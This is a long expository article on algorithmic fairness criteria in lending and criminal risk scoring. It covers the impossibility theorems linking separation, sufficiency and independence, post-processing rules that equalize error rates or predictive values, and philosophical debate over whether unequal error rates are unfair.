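Separation holds because the outcome determines the score. Sufficiency holds because, given the number of missed payments, every pattern with that number is equally likely in both groups. For a score of 2, the chance that the borrower missed the first two payments is (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3 in one group and (3/64)/(9/64) = 1/3 in the other. Yet the groups have very different outcomes, since 12.5% of the first group and 42% of the second miss no payments. The score is also imperfect, because it does not show which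 payments a borrower misses. But it has to predict the number of missed payments without error, and the groups differ only in that number. No bank could do this in advance, so the exception has little practical use.

In 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* replaced full support with a much weaker assumption for any number of outcomes. The criteria conflict if people with every possible outcome sometimes receive a particular decision, and so do members of at least one group whose outcomes differ from the overall pattern. For example, they conflict if a bank offers three tiers of credit and some good, middling and bad borrowers from every group end up in the middle tier, because that tier alone links all the outcomes in the equation above. Real decisions nearly always meet this assumption, but Benger and Ligett's example does not, because no number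 of missed payments is compatible with all eight patterns.

Independence, which requires equal selection rates, also conflicts with sufficiency and separation. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ for a yes-or-no outcome, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. Independence would give both groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average predicted default rate, but sufficiency requires each group's average to equal its own base rate. A score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it carries no information about the outcome. With three or more outcomes there is again a narrow exception, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* describes. If two groups repay on time equally often and differ only in how many of the rest pay late rather than default, a decision that treats late payers and defaulters alike can satisfy both independence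 and separation.

Sufficiency can even be impossible by itself. Benger and Ligett show that a score satisfying it must contain at least as much information about a person's group as the outcome does. But a score cannot contain more information about group than the file the bank computes it from. So if default rates differ between groups and the bank removes everything that reveals group from the file, no score can satisfy sufficiency. In the extreme case of a blank file, every applicant gets the same score, but 50% of applicants in group H default, compared with 20% in group L.

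### The exceptions in one place

| Conditions that conflict | Ways to meet them all |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV, FPR and FNR for a decision | Equal base rates; no false positives in either group; no true positives in either group; nobody flagged, so that PPV is undefined |
| Separation and sufficiency, two outcomes | Equal base rates; a score or decision that identifies the outcome without error, on whatever scale |
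| Calibration and equal average scores within each outcome | Equal base rates; a perfect score |
| Base rate tracking (differences) and equal average scores within each outcome | Equal base rates; a perfect score |
| Separation and sufficiency, any number of outcomes | Group independent of outcome; outcomes with different mixes of groups never share a score |

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the conditions but do not guarantee it. Suppose 50% of applicants in both groups would default, but the bank's test is right 80% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in the other. The error rates are 20% and 40%, and the PPVs are 80% and 60%, so the decision violates both criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates are equal, a bank can always satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless for choosing borrowers.

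Trivial predictors, which flag everyone or no one, satisfy separation but violate sufficiency whenever base rates differ, though Miconi also lists them among the exceptions. If the bank refuses everyone, the share of refused applicants in each group who would have defaulted is that group's base rate. If it refuses no one, the share of borrowers in each group who default is also the base rate.

### Common misreadings

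Any two of the three rates in Chouldechova's identity can be equal across groups at the same time, though people sometimes take the theorems to rule this out. In each row below, group H comes first.

| Rates held equal | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR and FNR | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| PPV and FNR | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |

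Miconi notes that a decision can even equalize PPV, the false negative rate and Thorndike's ratio at once, as in the middle row. In that row, the bank refuses exactly as many people as would default, 500 in group H and 200 in group L. However, the false positive and false omission rates then differ between the groups.

mathbabe's *Two out of three “fairness” criteria can be satisfied* (2017), a blog post on Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, makes the same point about calibration and the two error rates. But a bank may not be able to choose any pair it likes with the test it has. The last two rows of the table need a more accurate test for group L than the bank's 80% test. Calibrated scores have a similar limit. Would-be defaulters in group H must average at least 0.5, their group's base rate, while the 80% test cannot bring those in group L above 0.41. Without a better test for group L,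 the bank cannot combine calibration with equal averages for defaulters.

Equal PPV alone does not determine which group has the higher rate of each error. In the last row, the group with the higher base rate has the same false positive rate and a much higher false negative rate, the reverse of what ProPublica found for false negatives. The direction is fixed only if FOR is also equal. If PPV is 80% and FOR is 20% in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, and the false negative rates are 20% and 56%. The group with the higher base rate then has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, as ProPublica found. This always happens under sufficiency when base rates differ and flagged people have the positive outcome more often than the rest. The theorems do not establish why the base rates differ or whether the records measure them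 properly. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility "as a cover for obvious injustices".

Meeting both criteria, in the rare cases where it is possible, would not prove a score fair either. In the theorem that gives their paper its title, Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a score can pass any finite list of criteria of a certain broad kind and still fail another. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the failed criterion may concern a difference between the groups that is irrelevant to the decision.

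A calibrated score can give equal error rates at a particular threshold. Summaries of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem often say it cannot, which is perhaps the most consequential misreading. The claim is true if the score has only two values that double as the decision, but the theorem's balance conditions concern average scores, not the error rates at one threshold. The bank's calibrated score gives equal error rates at its threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.6, which refuses a fifth of the repayers in group H and nobody in group L. The theorem does rule out equal error rates at all thresholds at once, because that would amount to separation of the score. Stewart and colleagues complain that writers use "equalised odds" for both the condition on averages and the stricter one on whole distributions, and so misreport results. They also cite a 2020 paper in which Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration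 of the score, but equal error rates only of the decision based on it.

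## From 2016: decision rules built to satisfy one criterion

Despite the impossibility theorems, a bank can satisfy separation or sufficiency alone if it can find a suitable rule for turning scores into decisions. Since 2016, computer scientists have developed such rules for banks and courts that already have a score and don't want to retrain the model behind it. They call this approach post-processing. Equalizing error rates this way is fairly simple. Equalizing PPV and FOR together is harder, and an exact method for scores with a limited number of values appeared only in 2026.

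### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues published the standard method for separation in 2016. Each threshold on a score gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. Plotting these pairs for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, produces the group's ROC curve, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the bank refuses nobody, to (1, 1), where it refuses everybody. A score that predicts nothing gives a diagonal line between these points, and a better score gives a curve that rises further above the diagonal.

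To satisfy separation, the bank must be at the same point on the plot for every group. If the groups' curves cross, the bank can set each group's threshold to reach the crossing point, and these thresholds usually differ. But the curves may meet only at the corners, or cross at a point with too many errors of one kind. The bank can then toss a weighted coin to choose between two thresholds, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between their points on the plot. It can therefore reach every point between a group's curve and the diagonal. The points it can reach for all groups lie under every curve. The best one is on the upper edge of this shared area, and its position along the edge depends on how much each kind of error costs.

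Suppose a bank has a yes-or-no test that is right 80% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another, for defaulters and repayers alike. The false positive and true positive rates are 20% and 80% in the well-predicted group, and 40% and 60% in the badly predicted one. The bank can't achieve the better rates in the badly predicted group, but it can equalize the rates by ignoring the test for a random two thirds of the well-predicted group's applicants and tossing a fair coin for each of them instead. That group's true positive rate becomes 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%, and its false positive rate becomes 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 50% = 40%. Separation now holds, but only because the bank made its decisions worse for one group without improving them for the other.

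A finer score allows a less drastic rule. The bank refuses everyone above an upper threshold, lends to everyone below a lower one, and decides at random only for people in between. If it wants to equalize just one of the two error rates, as Cole proposed in 1973, and the score is fine enough, it can use one fixed threshold per group without randomizing.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is the best possible prediction from a person's file and group, then the best rule with equal error rates depends only on the score and the group. In that case, the bank gains nothing by going back to the files. If the score is nearly the best possible, the rule built from it is nearly the best too.

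### A lender with credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. They counted anyone who failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the next 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. A common cut-off for prime loans was 620, which corresponded to a default rate of 18% by this broad definition, but only about 2% on an individual new loan. They imagined a lender that breaks even at an 18% default rate, so that one bad loan costs as much as about 4.6 good loans earn (82/18). They compared five rules for four racial and ethnic groups.

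| Rule | What is equal across groups | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The default rate at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who get loans | 92.8% |
| Separation | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who get loans | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who get loans | 69.8% |

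Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would not default were much less likely to get loans than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removed that difference but reduced profit by 7.2%. Separation reduced profit by nearly three times as much because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white people. It had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict, which also made it slightly harder for reliable applicants in all groups to get loans.

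These figures describe a hypothetical lender and scores more than twenty years old, so they are a poor guide to what separation would cost a bank today. But the reason for the gap between equal opportunity and separation still applies wherever a score is more accurate for some groups than for others.

### Calibration with one kind of error equalized

A bank may want to keep its scores calibrated within groups and also equalize one kind of error across them. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) works out when this is possible. It measures errors by average scores instead of counting decisions. The false positive measure is s₀, the average score of repayers, and the false negative measure is 1 − s₁, where s₁ is the average score of defaulters.

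As in the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, calibration requires p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀ in a group with default rate p, so any change that raises 1 − s₁ raises s₀ in proportion, and vice versa. If the bank already has the best calibrated score it can get for each group, it can equalize either of these errors across the groups only by making the score worse for the group with the smaller error.

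Suppose a bank uses the 80% test on two groups, with default rates of 50% and 40%, and turns the results into calibrated scores. Would-be defaulters then average 0.68 in the 50% group and 0.61 in the 40% group. To equalize these averages, the bank picks 39% of the applicants in the 50% group at random, discards their test results and gives each of them a score of 0.5. The scores remain calibrated, because half of a random sample from that group would default. The average for defaulters in the 50% group falls to 0.61, but the average for repayers there rises from 0.32 to 0.39. Repayers in the 40% group average 0.26, so the gap between the two groups' repayers more than doubles.

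No other method does better on these measures than discarding results at random. Any calibrated score that gives defaulters in the 50% group an average of 0.61 must also give repayers in that group an average of 0.39. A different method could only spread the same total error differently among individuals.

Pleiss and colleagues raised two objections to their own method. It equalizes errors by making predictions worse for one group, and it chooses at random which members of that group are affected. They replied that the damage to the group is unavoidable under these conditions. Another method might spread the damage more evenly, but it would produce at least as many errors, each of which could be tragic for the person affected. They called the combination of constraints "somewhat worrying to use in practice".

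Their experiments support this caution. On census data about income, equalizing the false negative measure between women and men increased the difference in the false positive measure. On medical data about 906 adults, the method changed little because a weighted sum of the two measures was already similar for middle-aged people and seniors. The method failed on the COMPAS data. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group that group's base rate. Even if all white defendants had that score, those with no new arrest would average lower than Black defendants with no new arrest did under COMPAS. The bank's groups H and L have the same problem. If everyone in group L had a score of 0.2, repayers there would average 0.2, still below the 0.32 average for repayers in group H.

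Pleiss and colleagues concluded that practitioners may do better choosing either calibration or equal error rates than pursuing a weakened form of both.

### How a threshold breaks sufficiency

Many decision-makers start with scores that nearly satisfy sufficiency. In 2019, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt argued that ordinary training tends to produce such scores as a by-product, a result cited in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022). Training tends to do this because a gap of d between a score and a group's actual default rate adds d² of avoidable squared error. For example, if 35% of the people in one group with a score of 0.3 default, changing their scores to 0.35 would reduce the average squared error among them by 0.05² = 0.0025.

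Training a model to minimize squared error will therefore close large gaps even without a separate requirement to do so, as long as the files contain enough information about people's groups. If the model's average squared error is within 0.0025 of the lowest achievable using both the file and the group, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.05.

A threshold can remove this advantage, as happened with the bank's refused applicants who scored 0.6 or 0.9. Another example has two groups of 1,000 applicants, again with perfectly calibrated scores.

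| Score | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 350 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bank refuses 300 people in each group. In group 1, 200 of them have a score of 0.9 and 100 have a score of 0.6, so PPV is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. In group 2, 100 have a score of 0.9 and 200 have a score of 0.6, so PPV is (0.9 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.7. FOR also differs, at about 13% in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

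In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) state the general rule that applying a threshold to a score preserves separation but not necessarily sufficiency. For a calibrated score, PPV is the average score of the people flagged, and FOR is the average score of everyone else. These averages can differ between groups because sufficiency allows the groups to have different score distributions. Separation requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores within each outcome, so any shared threshold gives them equal error rates.

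A single threshold can still equalize PPV in special cases, for example if the bank refuses only people with the highest score and that score exists in both groups. Canetti and colleagues proved that if the same score values occur in both groups, separate thresholds let the bank give both groups the same PPV, at any value between the higher of the two base rates and the highest score. The bank may have to randomize among people exactly at the threshold, and FOR will generally differ between the groups.

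Equalizing PPV can also hurt the group that the bank meant to help. Suppose, as in one of Canetti and colleagues' examples, that a positive outcome now means repayment and one group has a higher repayment rate. With a single threshold, the borrowers the bank accepts from that group are more likely to repay on average. To equalize PPV, the bank has to accept weaker applicants from the group that was already better off, or require higher scores from the other group.

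### Deferring decisions, and picking the worst applicants

Canetti and colleagues suggested letting the rule abstain. The bank sets two thresholds for each group, refuses applicants above the upper one, lends to those below the lower one and passes everyone in between to another decision-maker. If both groups have the same score values, there are always thresholds that equalize PPV and FOR among the cases the rule decides. Deferring more cases, and choosing them differently, can equalize the error rates among decided cases as well.

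In the example above, the bank could keep its decisions for group 1. In group 2 it would refuse 150 people (all those with a score of 0.9 and 50 of those with 0.6), lend to 408 (all those with 0.1 and 58 of those with 0.3) and defer the other 442. Both groups would have a PPV of 80% and a FOR of about 13%. But 44% of group 2, and nobody in group 1, would have to wait for another decision.

On COMPAS data for 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, this method approximately equalized PPV and FOR while deferring fewer than 20% of cases, but the resulting rule was much stricter toward Black defendants. Someone must still decide the deferred cases, and the impossibility theorems apply to the whole process. Abstention therefore helps most when whoever decides them has much better information, such as the result of a more expensive investigation.

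Baumann and colleagues asked how a decision-maker would maximize its gains if a regulator required equal PPV or equal FOR across groups. They assumed that scores vary continuously and that each group has people with scores in every part of the range from 0 to 1. If only one of the two measures must be equal, the best rule uses one threshold per group. Surprisingly, for one group it may be best to select the people *below* the threshold.

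They illustrated this with an invented lender that gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. PPV here is the share of borrowers who repay. A large group of 20,000 applicants has a repayment rate of 39%, and a small group of 2,000 has a rate of 60%. Without any fairness constraint, the lender accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is above 30%. When PPV must be equal in both groups, the most profitable choice is a common PPV of 56%. To reach it, the lender raises its threshold to 37% in the large group. In the small group, it accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is below 84% and turns away the safest applicants.

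This happens because 56% is lower than the small group's repayment rate of 60%, which is the PPV the lender would get by lending to everyone in that group. Choosing the best applicants would raise the PPV, so the lender can lower it to 56% only by rejecting good applicants. A higher common PPV would avoid this, but the lender would have to reject profitable applicants from a group ten times as large. When Baumann and colleagues made the groups equal in size, the lender no longer rejected the best applicants, but it required a 44% chance of repayment from the group that repaid less often and only 8% from the other.

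They found a similar effect with a risk score they trained on ProPublica's data. If releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not, the best single rule is to detain everyone with a risk above 15%. Requiring equal PPV raises the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lowers it to 5% for all others. Nearly everyone who is not white would then be detained, even if a regulator had chosen equal PPV to protect minority defendants.

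### The best rule with equal PPV and FOR

Baumann and colleagues also found the best rules for full sufficiency when scores are continuous, but many real scores, including the COMPAS deciles, take only a few values. Benger and Ligett solved that case in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, using a geometric argument.

They start with one group and a calibrated score, and plot PPV against FOR. If p is the group's base rate and q is the share of the group that the bank refuses, then

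p = q × PPV + (1 − q) × FOR.

For a fixed q, a higher PPV therefore means a lower FOR, so both improve together. The bank gets the highest PPV by refusing the riskiest applicants first until it has refused a share q, choosing at random among people with the last score if refusing them all would exceed q. If it ignores the scores and refuses people at random, PPV and FOR both equal p. By mixing these two rules, the bank can reach every pair of values in between.

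Repeating this for every q between 0 and 1 gives the group's feasible region, the set of all pairs of PPV and FOR that a rule based on the score can achieve. The best pairs are on its outer edge. Thresholds without randomness give a few corner points along this edge, one for each cut the bank can make between two score values, so a score with ten values gives only nine.

A decision satisfies sufficiency when every group has the same pair, so the pair must lie in the overlap of the groups' regions. Benger and Ligett proved that the best pair is on the edge of the overlap, whatever the relative costs of the two errors. For a given total number of refusals, a higher common PPV means fewer wrong refusals and fewer bad loans, so the bank should make PPV as high as the overlap allows.

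The edge of the overlap follows the edge of one group's region and then perhaps another's. A point on it usually lies inside the region of at least one group, and no threshold for that group, even a randomized one, can reach it. The overlap's edge may contain no point that corresponds to an ordinary threshold in either group. Searching through pairs of thresholds can therefore miss the best rule, or find no rule that satisfies sufficiency.

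For groups 1 and 2 above, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best common pair is a PPV of 70% and a FOR of 20%. Group 2 already has these values with the threshold at 0.5. Group 1 has better values, 80% and 13%, so the bank has to make worse decisions there to match. It must refuse 260 people, of whom 182 would default. One way is to refuse 145 of the 200 people who score 0.9, 80 of the 100 who score 0.6, and 35 of the 600 who score 0.1. The bank then lends to some applicants with a 90% chance of default while refusing some with a 10% chance. Mistakes in group 1 rise from 150 to 226, and mistakes in group 2 stay at 230.

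Baumann and colleagues had proved a similar result for continuous scores. They call a rule fair within a group if everyone it selects from that group has at least as high a chance of the positive outcome as everyone it rejects. Under their assumptions, the best rule that satisfies sufficiency breaks this condition in every group but one.

Benger and Ligett's algorithm finds the best pair by following the edge of the overlap piece by piece. On each curved piece, it only has to solve a quadratic equation and check the endpoints. They tried it on three datasets, counting both kinds of error equally.

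| Data | Groups | Accuracy without a constraint | Accuracy with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores | Black and white | 88.19% | 86.76% |
| COMPAS | Black and white | 66.29% | 65.63% |
| Census data on income, California | Women and men | 81.90% | 81.67% |

On the credit data, a positive outcome is repayment. Without the constraint, PPV was 91% for white people and 79% for Black people, and FOR was 20% and 13%, respectively. The new rule has a PPV of 91% and a FOR of 23% in both groups, so equalizing FOR raised it for everyone. The small loss of accuracy amounts to about 12% more mistakes. A threshold gives the best rule for Black people but cannot produce the rule for white people.

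For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett gave each score from 1 to 10 the overall rearrest rate of the people who received it, ignoring race. This treats COMPAS as perfectly calibrated within groups, which is only roughly true. The best rule flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more, a lower threshold than it would use without the constraint. The rule for white defendants is closest to flagging scores of 6 or more, though it is not exactly a threshold. As in the two earlier studies, making a flag mean the same thing in both groups leads to a stricter standard for Black defendants, which works against equal false positive rates.

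The census experiment is the most realistic of the three because the team had to train a model and calibrate its scores before applying the method to new people. The scores were only approximately calibrated, so sufficiency also held only approximately. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average gap in PPV fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the average gap in FOR fell from 3.3 points to 0.4. Benger and Ligett proved that neither gap can exceed twice the largest calibration error.

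### When no such rule exists

A common PPV must be higher than every group's base rate and no higher than any group's top score. A common FOR must be lower than every group's base rate. The bank's original groups H and L cannot meet these conditions with the 80% test, because the PPV would have to be above 50%, the base rate in group H, and the highest calibrated score in group L is only 50%.

The only remaining way to satisfy sufficiency without making the same decision for everyone is to decide by group alone. For example, the bank could refuse everyone in group H and lend to everyone in group L. Sufficiency then holds trivially, because no one in one group gets the same decision as anyone in the other, so there is nothing to compare. This rule is clearly unfair, which is a good reason to check how a rule satisfies a criterion as well as whether it does.

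Each additional group adds another region that the common pair must lie in, so the overlap can shrink but not grow. Benger and Ligett expect that exact sufficiency will often be impossible with many groups, and suggest seeking rules that keep differences in PPV and FOR small. Baumann and colleagues add that a smaller overlap forces rules further from each group's best thresholds, which increases unfairness within groups.

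### Objections to group-specific and random rules

Nearly all of these methods require the decision-maker to know and use each person's group. In the United States this may be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the 1991 ban on adjusting employment test scores by race also forbids different cut-offs for different races. Researchers still disagree about whether the law should treat a threshold meant to correct unequal errors the same as one an employer adopts out of prejudice.

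One reply is that ignoring group membership isn't neutral. Canetti and colleagues argue that even when a score is calibrated within groups, turning it into a decision loses different information in each group, so group membership becomes relevant again. Hardt and colleagues note that if other data in the file reveal race, a race-blind rule is the same as the rule that maximizes profit in each group separately. These are good reasons to doubt that a single threshold guarantees equal treatment, but they do not make separate thresholds lawful.

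Whether it is unfair to correct a score for group can also depend on facts missing from the data. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical scores. One combines applicants' financial records with a feature such as the languages they speak at home, which helps to predict default only because it reveals their group. Correcting this score to satisfy separation removes the language feature, which seems like an end to profiling. The other score is wealth, which alone determines the chance of repayment. Correcting it means adjusting people's wealth according to their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". They chose the numbers so that group, outcome, original score and corrected score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on these four quantities can show whether the correction removes unequal treatment or introduces it.

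"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" defends separation mainly with an argument close to Cole's for her own rule, that the institution should bear the losses from a poor predictor. Under separation, bad predictions for any group reduce the bank's profits, so the bank has a reason to collect better data, and only the bank can improve its model. A rule that maximizes profit gives it little reason to improve its predictions for a small group. This argument is strongest for a business that loses money on bad decisions, and weaker for a court. Even when the institution is a bank, separation can harm applicants. In the example with tests that were right 80% and 60% of the time, it doubled the risk of a wrongful refusal for reliable applicants in the well-predicted group, from 20% to 40%, and nobody in the other group gained anything until the bank found a better test.

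Random rules can also give different decisions to two people in the same group with identical files. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a random draw would be an awkward reason to give. Hardt and colleagues reduced the problem in their credit study by randomizing only between two thresholds, chosen so that the fewest people fell between them. A decision-maker can also avoid randomizing by equalizing only one quantity, though for PPV this may lead to rejecting the best applicants. Using a fixed list of exceptions instead of a random draw would make decisions repeatable, but the bank would still have to refuse some people while lending to riskier ones.

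A further objection is that a rule may harm the people it favors. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled how decisions change a group over time. They found that common fairness criteria do not generally improve a group's position, even after one round of decisions, and can worsen it in cases where an unconstrained rule would not. In lending, for example, a lower threshold gives more people loans, but those who default have worse credit records than if the bank had refused them.

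Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when a decision-maker can no longer invest in better features and more data. Pleiss and colleagues similarly thought the most meaningful change to COMPAS would be more accurate predictions for Black defendants.

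## From 2017: whether unequal error rates are unfair

Equalizing error rates usually requires a bank or court to treat people who pose the same risk differently. Since 2017, several statisticians and philosophers have argued that this is a good reason not to equalize them, and that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Defenders of separation reply that someone who would have repaid a loan or stayed out of trouble should not be more likely to be misjudged because of their group. Sufficiency also has critics, because even a score designed to discriminate can satisfy it.

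### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 0.5. Two groups have 1,000 members each. In group 1, half the members have a risk of 0.8 and half have a risk of 0.2. In group 2, a quarter have a risk of 0.8 and the rest have a risk of 0.2.

| | Group 1: would reoffend | Group 1: would not | Group 2: would reoffend | Group 2: would not |
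|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court detains (risk 0.8) | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Court releases (risk 0.2) | 100 | 400 | 150 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 350 | 650 |

PPV is 80% and FOR is 20% in both groups, so the decision satisfies sufficiency. But the false positive rate is 20% in group 1 (100/500) and about 8% in group 2 (50/650), while the false negative rate is 20% in group 1 and 43% in group 2. The court has the best possible information about everyone and holds everyone to the same standard. The error rates differ only because more members of group 1 are high-risk.

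To equalize the false positive rates, the court would have to stop applying the same standard to both groups. It could release 308 of the 500 high-risk members of group 1 at random, about 246 of whom would reoffend. Or it could detain 100 low-risk members of group 2, 80 of whom would not have reoffended.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that differences in error rates reflect the distribution of risk within each group more than the quality of the decisions. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Comparing people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, shows whether a court holds both groups to the same standard. An error rate also depends on people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups held to the same standard.

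Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging many more Black people with minor drug offenses. If the new defendants pose little risk of violence, the court releases them. The new charges increase the number of harmless Black defendants but not the number detained, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the policy has arguably hurt Black people. In the table, adding 500 harmless defendants to group 1 and releasing them all would halve that group's false positive rate to 10%.

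They also doubt that equal false positive rates would encourage courts to collect better data, as Hardt and colleagues had suggested. In a model that Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted to the Broward County records, predictions of violent rearrest were about equally accurate for both races, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Worse information about Black defendants therefore did not explain their higher false positive rate. They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving groups of high-risk and low-risk people their average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

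This is a strong objection to equalizing false positive rates alone, but a weaker one to separation, which also requires equal false negative rates. A court that had to equalize both could not use a nearly useless score for one group, because that score would miss far more of the people who go on to reoffend.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already estimated how much violent crime a court would fail to prevent if it followed various fairness criteria. They first proved that if risk varies continuously, the best rule with equal false positive rates uses one threshold per group. Any other rule must detain some members of a group while releasing riskier members of the same group. The court could then release some of the lower-risk detainees and detain a larger number of the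 riskier people without changing the false positive rate, because riskier people are less likely to be harmless. It would detain the same number of harmless people, but more people who would have committed a violent crime.

For the estimates, they used ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and white defendants and counted arrests for violent crime within two years. Their own risk model, trained without race, was slightly more accurate than the COMPAS score for violence (an AUC of 0.75 versus 0.73). Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. For each criterion, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime, then tested them on defendants who were not in the model's training data.

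| What the rule equalizes between races | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means that a court concerned only with preventing violent crime would release the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk person means releasing a riskier one. But the rule that prevents the most violent crime has large racial disparities. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

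The 7% figure is for equal false positive rates only, and full separation would increase violent crime by at least as much. But the estimate assumes that detention prevents two years of violent crime, while detention before trial usually ends sooner. The estimate also uses an ideal rule that no court was using as its baseline, so it does not show that crime would rise by 7% if a real court changed its practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not think these estimates were enough to decide what courts should do. They pointed out that a court can reduce wrongful detention for everyone while keeping a single threshold, by collecting better data, raising the threshold or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

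The 2018 paper also claims that equalizing false positive rates can hurt both groups. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. In Broward County, the best way to equalize false positive rates would then be to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper assigns these figures to the opposite races, but this must be a slip, since it goes on to call the threshold for white defendants too strict.) White defendants would face unnecessary detention, and if most victims of violent crime live in the offender's own community, Black communities would suffer from the release of riskier people. This conclusion depends on 25% being the right threshold for both groups, so anyone who thinks jail does more damage to Black defendants could reject it.

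### Coins and term papers

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tried to show that a perfectly fair prediction can violate nearly every criterion at once, even when base rates are equal. In his thought experiment, each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

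Suppose that in room A, 12 people each have a coin labeled 0.75 and 8 each have a coin labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people each have a coin labeled 0.6 and 10 each have a coin labeled 0.4. On average, 10 of the 20 coins in each room will land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
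| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |

The predictions violate separation, and the yes-or-no predictions also violate sufficiency. Yet no algorithm could do better, and the room doesn't influence anyone's score. The scores are calibrated within each room, and Hedden concludes that, of the eleven criteria he lists, such calibration is the only one that fairness might require. He accepts that violating one of the other ten can be evidence of unfairness. He limits his claim to predictions, since people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

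Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a defendant's risk score describes how other people with similar records behaved. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for predictions about people. There is also nothing more to learn about a coin before someone flips it, whereas a court that knew more about defendants with a risk score of 0.8 might find that some are almost certain to reoffend and others are almost certain not to. The reply limits Hedden's conclusion, but it does not establish that a court owes people equal error rates.

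Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates with an example about a teacher who grades two class sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 these numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are right. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 get a B (10%), but 4 of the 10 A papers in section 2 get one (40%). Filbert, whose A paper in section 2 got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in section 1.

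Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. The teacher would have graded him by the same procedure, and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if people have no reason to prefer another group's position, they cannot complain that the procedure is unfair to their group.

The example is less clear-cut than Long suggests. In section 1, 18 of the 20 As are right, but in section 2 only 6 of the 10 are, so the grades meet only the PPV half of sufficiency. Whether Filbert has a complaint depends on why the error rates differ. If the teacher were equally likely to misjudge any A paper, the two sections would have the same error rate, as with the bank's 80% test. Since the rates are 10% and 40%, either the A papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline or the teacher let the section influence the grades. If the papers were closer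 to the borderline, Filbert's would probably have got a B in either section, and Long is right. If the teacher expected less of section 2, Filbert does have a reason to wish he had been in section 1.

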